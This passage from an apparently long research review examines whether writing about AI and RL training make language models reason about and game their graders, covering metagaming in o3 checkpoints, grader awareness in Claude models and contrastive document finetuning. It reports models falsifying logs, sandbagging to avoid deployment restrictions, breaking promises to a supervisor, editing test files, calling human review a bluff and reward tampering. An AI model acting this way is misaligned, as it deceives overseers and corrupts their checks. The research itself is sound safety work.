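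Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned (against what the AI's developers would want), such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had based the added documents on some of the questions, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per question. They held back the rest to see whether the effect spread. The versions chose the misaligned action this often:

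| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to the held-back questions, while bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. The filtered version is the most relevant to leaderboard text because it shows that ordinary writing about AI, in the amount that occurs naturally, can change a model's choices. But the filter probably removed many model announcements and rankings along with the stories of rogue machines, so we can't tell which kind of writing made the difference. The questions also didn't measure whether a model pursued scores.

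All four versions then went through the same supervised training and the same training on preferred and rejected answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. But the version trained on extra text about misbehaving AI also ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. If so, exposing a model to a lot of text about cheating on benchmarks might make it easier to train the model not to cheat.

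### What RL does with an expectation

The proposed mechanism has two steps. Text gives the model an expectation of how an AI behaves under test, and RL then makes that behaviour more or less frequent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) expresses the second step as a reweighting of the answers a model would already give:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(k·r)

Here r is the reward for an answer and k sets how strongly training favors answers with higher reward. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 3 and that answers with reasoning about reward earn 1 while all others earn 0. Training then multiplies the odds of such reasoning by e³, or about 20. Haiku's original rate of 0.1% would rise to only 2%, while the 4.5% rate that followed the pro-hacking documents would rise to 49%. If training rewarded the other answers instead, the 4.5% rate would fall to 0.2%.

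Hu and colleagues have some direct evidence for this. They took models whose reward-seeking reasoning had become rare after supervised training and trained them with RL, using a grader that accepted hacks. All the models hacked more, but those that had earlier read the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the rest. The documents' influence had therefore persisted through supervised training, though it was hidden. Similarly, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Gandhi and colleagues in which a model that had stopped improving under RL was able to keep improving after training on extra text rich in particular reasoning habits.

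Larger experiments have given less consistent results. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI used the documents of Tice and colleagues to train a model about the size of its o4-mini during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later training. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI, another on documents about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same supervised training and RL on maths, code and reasoning questions. On the multiple-choice questions of Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. On tests in which the model worked as an agent, including impossible coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the copies did not differ significantly on average.

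In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a small amount of contrary training can override training on a large amount of text. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who send out trading ships according to a charter, even when another choice is more profitable. After further training on examples where the charter and profit favoured the same ship, the model followed the charter 90% of the time when the two conflicted. When 2% of those examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, though it could still recite it.

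In another experiment, the team replaced the examples with RL that rewarded both motives equally. The reweighting formula predicts no change here, but models that answered without written reasoning shifted towards the profit motive, and the charter documents made only an 8-point difference. Something besides the initial expectation and the reward must have influenced which motive prevailed.

Anthropic has had better results than OpenAI. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that models fall back on what they learned in pretraining wherever safety training leaves a gap. Training a model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut its rate of blackmail in a fictional dilemma from 65% to 19%. In the team's experiments, improvements of this kind lasted through RL. Anthropic's documents explained principles, while OpenAI's consisted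 of scenarios, which may account for some of the difference. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks later training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does.

### The missing experiment on leaderboard text

No published study appears to have directly tested what models learn from writing about leaderboards. The closest experiments used documents about AI systems that cheat, deceive or behave well. Most writing about leaderboards instead covers topics such as which model came top, by how much, and whether the test was fair. A model might learn from this writing that AI systems try to win, or it might learn only facts about benchmarks.

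In a direct test, researchers would make identical copies of one partly trained model and train each on a different batch of text. The first copy would get ordinary text with rankings, model announcements and benchmark discussions removed. The second would get the same text with that material left in at its natural rate, and the third would get several times as much of it. The fourth would get the same amount of extra writing as the third, but about other contests, such as sports tables or chess ratings, in case any talk of winning has the same effect. The researchers would remove test questions from all the text, because otherwise one copy might get more practice than another.

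All the copies would then go through identical RL on varied tasks, some with graders that a model could fool. OpenAI's three-way comparison is a good template, as is Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values depending on the documents they were trained on first. Adding the text late would keep the cost down, and Tice and colleagues found that late additions gave most of the benefit of good examples.

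The researchers would test the copies before RL and at several points during it. They would count how often each copy reasoned about its grader and check whether it followed the grader against the user's wishes on unfamiliar tasks. If leaderboard text creates an expectation that RL amplifies, the copies should differ slightly at the start and more as RL continues. If the text supplies only facts, the copies should behave alike and differ only in what they know about benchmarks. If RL produces reward-seeking without this text, reward-seeking should grow in every copy, including the one that never read about a leaderboard.

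A copy trained heavily on benchmark discussions may be better at recognising tests, and so behave better when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI raises the same concern about its own results. The tests would therefore need to include tasks that look like ordinary use.

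## How reasoning about graders grew during the training of OpenAI's o3

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked reasoning about graders across checkpoints from part of the RL that produced o3. They did not vary what the model had read before the RL. This part of the RL aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training, so safety training can't explain what changed.

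### Metagaming and evaluation awareness

The researchers call the habit metagaming. In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario. For example, a model fixing a bug might reason about which hidden tests will run on its code.

Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because a model can do it without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. A model that obeys a user only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming in all three settings. A model can also be wrong about the grader while metagaming. For example, it may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obeying a dangerous instruction.

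A late checkpoint often blurred these categories. In one test, it guessed in detail how a language model might score its answer, and called its situation both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". In another, it wrote, "But we only care about grade for this conversation." The researchers also tried steering, which here meant adjusting the model's internal activity towards or away from the idea of being tested, with mixed results. On some tests, steering in either direction removed the bad behaviour, which suggested to them that the model wasn't relying on the distinction between tests and real use.

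### What changed during the run

The researchers had a second model read each chain of thought and flag metagaming. The tasks were alignment evaluations, which tempt a model to deceive or break rules, and capability evaluations, which were hard engineering problems.

On the alignment evaluations, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this RL included no training on alignment tasks. On the capability evaluations, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming rose on both. The model had therefore become more inclined to reason about how its work would be checked, even on a kind of task it hadn't been trained on, and hadn't simply started calling every task an alignment test.

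In answer to readers' questions, the researchers said they saw a lot of metagaming when the model had to fix bugs in a codebase, but almost none on very simple programming exercises or single chat questions about AI research. The habit is broad, since it appears on engineering work, alignment tests and games, but these exceptions count against a drive that operates everywhere.

The model became more likely to bring up whether it was being tested, but it didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly.

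The researchers checked whether metagaming increased because the model was writing more and so had more chances to mention a grader. They used a test called Log Falsification, in which the model must record readings that exceed a required limit and is under pressure to falsify them. The share of attempts with metagaming rose steadily, while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

They also reversed the incentive in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In both versions, they told the model that it was in an evaluation. In the normal version, a score above a threshold would stop the model from being deployed, giving it a possible reason to do badly. In the reversed version, a score below the threshold would stop deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over the training run only in the normal version, so the model wasn't just reacting to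 the word "evaluation" in the prompt.

This result fits reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model faces a conflict when a high score brings a penalty. In the reversed version there is no conflict, since doing well serves every purpose. But a model that reads prompts carefully and has no interest in reward might also stop to think only when a prompt seems to contain conflicting demands.

The model rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in the run, but later it used them more often, and more often to mean something outside the scenario it was given that observes or scores its work. The researchers found these terms only after extensive reading by hand, so a keyword search for "grader" or "test" would have missed some of the reasoning. On the five alignment tests they studied most closely, the model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood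 Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used its name loosely for things related to testing, deception or alignment.

The model sometimes acted on this reasoning, for example by searching its working environment for a grader it assumed was there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report a similar rise in metagaming in newer RL runs at OpenAI. Reasoning about reward increased again when OpenAI gave safety-trained models further capability training, though the researchers haven't studied that case in depth.

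### Findings that cut the other way

The model's behaviour didn't follow its reasoning closely. In one test, the model privately answers a survey about the powers it would like in a later deployment. It must then give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse them if the answers look too power-seeking. Over the training run, the model considered more kinds of oversight and more theories about what the test rewarded. Its rate of misaligned actions fluctuated, with no significant net change. On many of the other alignment tests, the rate rose or stayed about as high.

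Successful reward hacking also remained very rare in the training tasks throughout this part of the run, so the model is unlikely to have learned to think about graders mainly because cheating was rewarded. Thinking about hidden tests can help even an honest programmer find the cases a program has to handle. If that is why metagaming grew, RL was reinforcing a useful working habit. The study didn't measure how much metagaming raised the model's scores, which Meinke's toy model would need.

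The researchers looked for signs of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They found no case of the model adopting a malicious persona. They also ran some of the tests on which other models trained to reward-hack had shown emergent misalignment, and found no misaligned answers or reasoning.

It was often unclear why the model misbehaved. Its chain of thought went back and forth between theories about the test and could end in either a good or a bad action. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can also act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so they directly changed the beliefs of checkpoints from an o3 run.

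### Metagaming after safety training and in real use

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training and released it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last checkpoint from their part of the RL with the released model on three of the tests, with very different results:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |
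| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The Impossible Coding Task tests whether the model falsely claims success when asked for a software change that can't be made. Metagaming hardly fell on this task, but on Log Falsification both metagaming and bad behaviour nearly disappeared. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. The researchers don't yet know which, and are working on methods to find out.

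Both rates rose on the sandbagging test. The finished model seemed to misbehave there at least partly to avoid restrictions on its deployment or abilities. A model that underperforms for this reason accepts a lower score, so the increase may not reflect a wish for a high score at all.

The researchers suggest that metagaming might survive safety training because that training also uses graders, and a model can pass by working out what they reward. When the model guesses wrong, it may learn a small correction to its guess more easily than a new motive.

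Metagaming is much rarer in the samples from real use. In a sample of recent traffic from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, automated flagging followed by human review found metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations. In a sample from ChatGPT, it appeared in about 0.03% of the model's turns. The two figures aren't comparable, because they come from different models and use different units. Both leave out anything the automated flagging missed. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model realised it was in real use.

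### A toy environment with a stray hint

The alignment tests have elaborate plots, so a model might think about graders because it is trying to tell whether the story is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* removes the plot, and the model only has to output a number. The prompt contains an instruction and a stray hint that an odd number, which the instruction doesn't call for, will earn a reward. The gaming rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the hint.

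The researchers compared an early checkpoint, a late checkpoint and the finished o3. The late checkpoint followed a hint labelled "reward", but not one labelled "cost" or "loss". Over the training run, the model also became more likely to follow hints labelled "score" or "grade". So the late checkpoint was responding to whether the label described something worth having, rather than obeying any conspicuous hint in its prompt. It also ignored a hint labelled "evaluation", which is harder to explain, since an evaluation isn't obviously bad and a model drawn to anything that resembles a test might be expected to follow that hint.

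In another version, the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a hard-to-read programming language made of eight punctuation marks. The late checkpoint decoded the hint entirely in its chain of thought and then followed it. A fixed reaction to the word "reward" can't explain the decoding, though it could explain what the model did after reading the word.

The late checkpoint's gaming rate never reached zero, even when the researchers told it that following the hint would be misaligned and then told it ever more firmly that they didn't want this. Confusion about what people wanted therefore doesn't fully explain its behavior. The rate also stayed above zero when the prompt warned that a stated percentage of answers would be checked, even when a check was almost certain. A final version warned that a human would read the reasoning behind any answer that broke the user's instructions. The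 model's reasoning sometimes treated this as a bluff: "they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review." Across different wordings of the instructions, the late checkpoint consistently gamed more than either the early one or the finished o3.

This is more direct evidence of reward-seeking than the metagaming counts, because the grader rewards something other than what the user wants and the model has to choose, though the task is very small and nothing is at stake. The researchers caution that the model repeatedly considers nearly every plausible reading of the prompt. They take the results to show which reading it leans towards and how that changes with training, and they advise against assuming that it believed each warning literally.

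A reader and one of the researchers also disagreed about what kind of reward-seeker the late checkpoint was, based on its behaviour in the toy environment. The reader called the task an honesty test, in which the model had revealed its misalignment. The reader argued that a schemer would be foolish to expose itself for such a trivial reward, so the model probably wanted reward for its own sake. The researcher replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint. Developers also seldom retrain a model heavily over misbehaviour this mild, so a schemer might risk little by misbehaving. The researcher thought that nobody can currently tell which kind it was.

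They also disagreed about why the finished o3 gamed less. The reader thought safety training had mostly worked for the right reasons. The researcher thought o3 had partly learned to recognise traps, and said that it explicitly reasoned about being tested in this task. But the team hadn't yet checked whether that reasoning caused its answers to change.

### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has seen similar reasoning while training its own models. Its staff used automated tools to review several hundred thousand RL transcripts for the *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8. The model mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models had, although Anthropic describes its impression of those earlier models as anecdotal. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent.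 Sometimes it chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch. In other cases it worked backwards from a stated baseline score to find the scoring formula, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

Anthropic was most interested in cases where the task didn't mention training or grading. In one, an early snapshot of the model had to schedule a social media post for a business on an almost bare computer. The instructions were to put one hashtag in the signature, not in the post itself. The model wrote in its reasoning, "what if the grader checks that the post's content" includes the signature, and then listed things the grader would probably check. In another case, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Instead of checking the date with the user, the model considered whether the grader's clock was running behind.

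These prompts were unusually detailed and the computers had few working programs, so the model had some clues that it wasn't helping an ordinary customer. In that sense, it guessed correctly that there was a grader. Anthropic was concerned that the model seemed to put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. Staff saw no clear examples of such open reasoning in the final model, which also misbehaved less overall than its predecessors. But Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, review a draft of the assessment, and one criticism in the review was that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

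A model may not write down all of its thoughts about graders, so Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity into short descriptions. Anthropic applied it to 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes, then used a classifier to look for descriptions of a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the classifier found signs of grader awareness that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned. It judged the awareness exploitative in 0.5% of all episodes, including some where the prompt mentioned grading. These results are preliminary. The tool can invent descriptions, and sampling so few points can miss awareness.

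In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic examined a version of Mythos 5 that differed from the final one. It sorted its coding tasks for training by how likely they were to encourage a model to exploit a language-model grader. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk group and increased there during training. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in that group. Usually, though, the model seemed only to assume that something would grade its work. A monitor that read the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes than the autoencoder. A separate measure of internal activity broadly matched the autoencoder's results on which tasks produced the most awareness.

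Anthropic then steered the model away from grader awareness on a sample of the high-risk tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, point out its good conduct, or say that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behaviour on these tasks also fell, as expected if it had learned these habits to please the grader. Its solutions to the coding problems changed little. Unlike the counts of metagaming in o3, steering provides evidence of cause and effect, but it mainly changed how the model presented its work.

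Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its staff using the model for coding, which fits the hypothesis that models act differently when a task looks graded. But grader awareness can't explain the whole difference, because when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same presentation habits became rarer while grader awareness fell only modestly. These results suggest habits fitted to one kind of grader more than a drive that appears on every task. Anthropic didn't test whether grader awareness teaches a model to exploit success criteria more generally. It suggests steering a model towards grader awareness and checking whether it cheats more.

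### Is metagaming a sound concept?

Critics of the OpenAI study object to its definition of metagaming as reasoning about oversight "outside of the narrative of the scenario". A language model receives only text, so to understand a request it has to infer who wrote it and why. Suppose two developers send identical requests to fix a bug. The first intends the request to be only about the bug. The second plans to run a set of tests and hopes the model will consider what they cover. Under the definition, the same reasoning about tests is metagaming for the first developer but not for the second. The model can't tell which developer sent the request without reasoning about the sender's intentions, which may itself count as metagaming.

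The critics' favourite example is a transcript that the researchers published. The late checkpoint is given a benchmark question and asked whether the text is part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. It reasons at length about who might have written the text and tries to recall which dataset it came from. The critics say a human reader might well do the same, because the wording is ambiguous and the question is explicitly about oversight. They argue that the researchers are treating ordinary comprehension as a suspicious trait.

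One of the two researchers replied that the critics had picked an unusually confusing case. The study had included it to show that the model's reasoning could be too tangled to label as aligned or misaligned, and the researcher conceded that the write-up should have said so more clearly. The researcher also accepted that the definition is loose and needs work, but defended the basic idea with simpler transcripts, in which a model has an ordinary task and starts reasoning about monitors or rewards that the task never mentions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't treat this as misconduct. They write that metagaming "does not in itself cause harm", and their definition excludes cases where the task supplies all the information about feedback and oversight.

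The criticism weakens some findings more than others. A figure such as 62.1% depends on how the model that reads the transcripts distinguishes understanding a task from metagaming. The rise from early to late checkpoints is less affected, because the tasks stayed the same while the model's reasoning about them changed. The toy environment largely avoids the problem, because the user's instruction was explicit and in some versions the researchers stated that they didn't want the model to follow the hint. The model's choice there is hard to explain as careful reading.

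## Testing whether behaviour follows beliefs about the grader

Written reasoning about a grader, like that of OpenAI's late o3 checkpoint, is weak evidence of motive, because it can be missing or have no effect on what the model does. To find out whether a belief about the grader matters, an experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too.

The easiest way to run this test is through the prompt. Højmark and colleagues ran it on an early and a late checkpoint from o3's RL, before safety training. Each prompt asked for a short Python function and described two conflicting preferences about how to write it. In most comparisons, one preference was the grader's and the other belonged to users or to OpenAI's leaders. The researchers swapped the two preferences in half of the prompts.

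Both checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but it was unclear which leaned further. The early checkpoint leaned further when the preferences appeared in the system or developer instructions. When they appeared in the user's message, the late checkpoint favoured the grader over users more strongly, by 69 points to 56, but the two checkpoints were almost level when the choice was between the grader and OpenAI's leaders. Five other prompt-based tests also split evenly. Adding one line that tends to make models think about a task's hidden purpose reversed GPT-5.5's results, from leanings of 19 and 40 points towards the grader to leanings of 9 and 5 points against it.

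The researchers expected reward-seeking to grow during RL. They think it did, and that the late checkpoint's reasoning about being tested hid the growth. But they accept that these results would look much the same if reward-seeking hadn't grown. They prefer a different method partly because it gave the ranking they expected, which is a little circular, so that method needs to be validated on models whose preferences are already known.

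### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Contrastive synthetic document finetuning trains two copies of the same model on invented documents containing opposite claims. This training instils the beliefs, so the test prompt doesn't have to mention anyone's preferences.

The researchers began with three choices of coding style that have no right answer. The first was whether to build a Python list in one line, with a list comprehension, or add the items one at a time in a for-loop. The second was between single and double quotation marks, and the third was between code that handles errors and code that stops when one occurs.

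They then chose four authorities that might care about these things: the grader (an automated OpenAI program that scores code during RL), the worldwide community of people who write code with language models, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law. They included EU law as a control because they expected it to have little influence on how a model writes code.

For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. One is the script of a training video in which an engineer explains that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. Another is the transcript of a staff meeting about an order from OpenAI's leaders to use double quotes. The documents describe what an authority wants but never how AI models respond. By contrast, Anthropic's documents about reward hacking described Claude's own behaviour, which a model could imitate.

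Next, the researchers trained the two copies. One read documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other read the reverse. Both authorities had the same number of documents and almost exactly the same number of tokens. Finally, both copies did the same programming tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions. In their shorter account, Højmark and colleagues define the result as

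Grader gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where each rate is the share of that copy's answers that use comprehensions. With invented rates, four kinds of model might score as follows:

| What drives the model's style | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
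|---|---|---|---|
| Its old habits | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| The grader's preference | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| The users' preference | 40% | 70% | −30 points |
| Having just read a lot about comprehensions | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

The last row shows how the subtraction removes the effect of mere exposure. Reading thousands of documents about comprehensions might make a model use them more, but both copies have read about them equally often, so this effect cancels out.

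If the documents described only the grader, a model that cared only about users might reason that graders reward what users like, and adopt the grader's style to help users. Højmark and colleagues saw similar reasoning in early experiments that used one authority at a time. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law requires comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell from the change whom it was trying to please. In the contrastive version, the model has also read that the rival authority wants the opposite, so it can't follow the grader as a way to please the rival.

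This protection applies only to the rival in the documents. A model that follows the grader over OpenAI's leadership might still assume that users agree with the grader, so the researchers tested the grader against each rival separately.

The paper reports many of its results in log-odds, because the rate of a habit that is already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move further in that direction. A rise from 40% to 70% is 30 percentage points and a rise from 90% to 97% is only 7, but both are about 1.3 in log-odds.

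### The trend during o3's training

The team applied the method to four checkpoints, from early to late in the run. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, which made 144 copies in all. Every copy did 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these placed the code inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report or disable a monitor, but the researchers looked only at the style of the code.

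Averaged over all 14 tasks, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals, and the estimated probability of growth rounded to 1.000 each time. The gap changed comparatively little in the three comparisons without a grader, so the late checkpoints hadn't just become more obedient to any authority they had read about. These controls still changed somewhat, with a probability of growth of 0.98 for users against EU law, but only 0.62 for users against OpenAI's leadership.

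The trend also varied by task. It was strong on short Python exercises, but on one set of ethical dilemmas the gap between grader and users probably shrank. On the ten added tasks, the probability that the gap grew was above 0.95 in 20 of the 30 comparisons with a grader.

### When the grader rewards dishonesty

A model might follow the grader's preference on a trivial matter of style, such as quotation marks, but still refuse to do anything wrong for it. Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote new documents about tasks that an AI agent can finish only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership demands that the agent finish the task by any means.

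They tested the copies on Broken Promises Coding. To finish a programming task, the model needs a file-editing tool, and to get permission to use the tool it must promise a supervisor never to use it. The copies broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
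| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked by hand, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It worked out that an honest answer would fail the unit tests and decided to make the promise and break it. Its reasoning continued, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor."

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the documents hadn't taught it to cheat. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, as one would expect from a reward-seeker that had already assumed its grader wanted finished work. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often after reading them. But all the copies had read about honesty,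 so this doesn't explain why the gap between them was so much larger at the late checkpoint.

The same pattern appeared on the Log Falsification test, where the gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. These two tests extend the finding from style to honesty. However, the promise test closely resembles situations in the documents, so the model didn't have to apply the belief to a very different situation.

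### Checking the method on models with known preferences

The o3 results would mean little if the method found a preference for the grader in every model. To check this, the team trained three model organisms from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On the short Python exercises, each model favoured the authority it had learned to please. For example, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

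On the other three kinds of task, the user-pleasing model still leaned slightly towards the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader and the training had to overcome that. The training did shift the model towards users on all four kinds of task. This supports using the method to detect a change more than it supports using it to decide which authority has the most influence.

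A better check used two models that the team hadn't made. Redwood Research had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with RL on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat by editing the files that contained the tests. On the short Python exercises, the average grader gap in the use of comprehensions changed as follows:

| Model | Before training to hack | After |
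|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had separately noticed that its gpt-oss model learned reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly, which matches the larger increase. Højmark and colleagues' documents didn't mention the hacks, and writing a list in one line is unrelated to editing a test file. If the models had learned only a fixed trick, a new belief about which list format the grader favours shouldn't have affected them so much. This is some of the study's best evidence that reward-seeking can extend beyond the behaviour that training rewarded, although both the training and the test involved Python code.

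It's less clear that cheating was the cause. The team compared each hacking model with its original, not with a copy that had received the same amount of RL on tasks where it couldn't cheat. Ordinary RL on code might also have widened the gap, as it seems to have done in o3.

### Other explanations for the gap

Later checkpoints may have absorbed the documents differently. When asked directly, all four checkpoints stated the grader's preferences almost perfectly, and their accuracy on the rivals' preferences showed no consistent trend. But later checkpoints referred to the documents more often while working. On the ten dilemma tasks, among the answers with the longest reasoning, the early checkpoint referred to them in about 1% and the late one in about 11%.

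Højmark and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew against every rival, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this left very little data. At most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any dilemma task qualified, and on several tasks none did.

The models' reasoning also mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, so perhaps the models recalled those documents more easily. That wouldn't necessarily count against reward-seeking, because each of the three model organisms had the best memory for the authority it had learned to please. Remembering the grader well could therefore result from caring about it. The study can't fully separate these explanations.

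Alternatively, RL may have made it easier for the model to believe that graders check coding style and harder to believe that company leaders care about quotation marks. The researchers asked the early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were on a 20-point scale. The late checkpoint rated them 0.2 to 0.9 points lower, with similar drops for all four authorities. The researchers call this weak evidence against the explanation. They haven't yet tried a rival authority closely tied to programming, such as Python's official style guide.

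OpenAI's own training may have made gpt-oss-120b reward-seeking before Redwood began, which could explain the 33-point gap in the unmodified model. But the model had also learned to rank OpenAI's policies above users' requests, so it may have followed the grader over users out of obedience to OpenAI, believing that the grader spoke for the company. Some early versions of the user-pleasing model reasoned this way. Comparing the grader with OpenAI's leadership is therefore more informative than comparing it with users, and the gap between the grader and leadership also grew in o3. The documents for one authority may also be more convincing than those for another, so a change between models that read the same documents is better evidence than the size of any single gap.

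The document training can also weaken the trait it is meant to help measure. On a separate test, the three model organisms took their own authority's side in 67% to 72% of cases before the training and 37% to 46% after it. On another test, Redwood's gpt-oss model no longer edited the test file more often than the unmodified model after the training, though it still passed an impossible test more often (39% compared with 16%). *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* explains that the team's software had to store both rounds of training in the same small set of added weights, so a model could forget the first round. The o3 experiments trained the whole model instead, but the team never broadly compared the models on unrelated prompts before and after the document training.

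*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* also suggests that current models probably want the grader's approval for its own sake, but the gap can't confirm this. To test it, researchers could change whether a model believes the grader has any power over the model's later goals, instead of changing what it thinks the grader likes.

### From one training run to benchmarks

The four checkpoints come from a single run in which the training was RL, so it's reasonable to attribute the trend to RL, but another run might turn out differently. The team also trained only one copy for each setting, and the probabilities it reports account for chance variation in a copy's answers but not for variation between training runs. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed within 4 points of one another. That is reassuring, though any two of the five document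 sets shared more than 80% of their documents.

The study doesn't identify which part of RL raised the gap. It doesn't vary the number of scored tasks, their variety, or how many had graders that a model could fool, so it doesn't test the toy model's prediction that more varied tasks favour reward-seeking. Researchers could test this prediction by giving copies of one model the same amount of RL on either a few kinds of task or many, then measuring each copy's grader gap.

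The link to benchmarks is weaker still. The documents were about graders that OpenAI uses in training, not public tests or leaderboards, and nearly all the test tasks involved writing code. One set of tasks, Agentic Coding, took its 133 exercises from a public programming benchmark, and the trend there was among the weakest. The probability that the grader gap had grown was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the rival. The models may have less drive to satisfy the grader on such tasks, or they may work on the programming without drawing on the documents at all.

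A more direct experiment would replace the training grader with a well-known leaderboard that rewards one style while users prefer another. But teaching a model beliefs about benchmarks can go wrong. The team once tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would make it unlearn things if it scored too highly on a benchmark, to see whether it would deliberately score lower. The model sometimes concluded that it had already unlearned them, and did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer smart enough to do well.

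## Whether cheating learned on some tasks spreads to others

Redwood Research's models learned something while editing test files that seems to have affected their choice of list format. When a model learns to cheat, three things could carry over to other tasks.

A model that learns to cheat on some tasks could be learning any of three things. It may learn a particular trick, such as ending a program before its tests can fail. The trick works on any grader with the same flaw, even if the model doesn't understand why. It may instead learn to search for a grader's weaknesses, by working out how a new grader assigns its score and looking for a way to get the score without doing the work. This is the closest of the three to a general drive to win evaluations. Finally, it may learn to see itself as a cheat, in which case it may also lie or sabotage work when it has no score to gain.

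If a model has learned only a specific trick, it should fail on graders that lack the flaw it exploits. If it has learned to look for ways to cheat, it should find new ones on new graders but behave normally in conversation. If its character has changed, it should behave badly in conversation too, which would be emergent misalignment.

### Two experiments from 2024

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of easily gamed tasks. Early tasks rewarded it for flattery, such as agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then tested the model on a task it had not seen in training, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. Editing that code is a form of reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces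 the reward.

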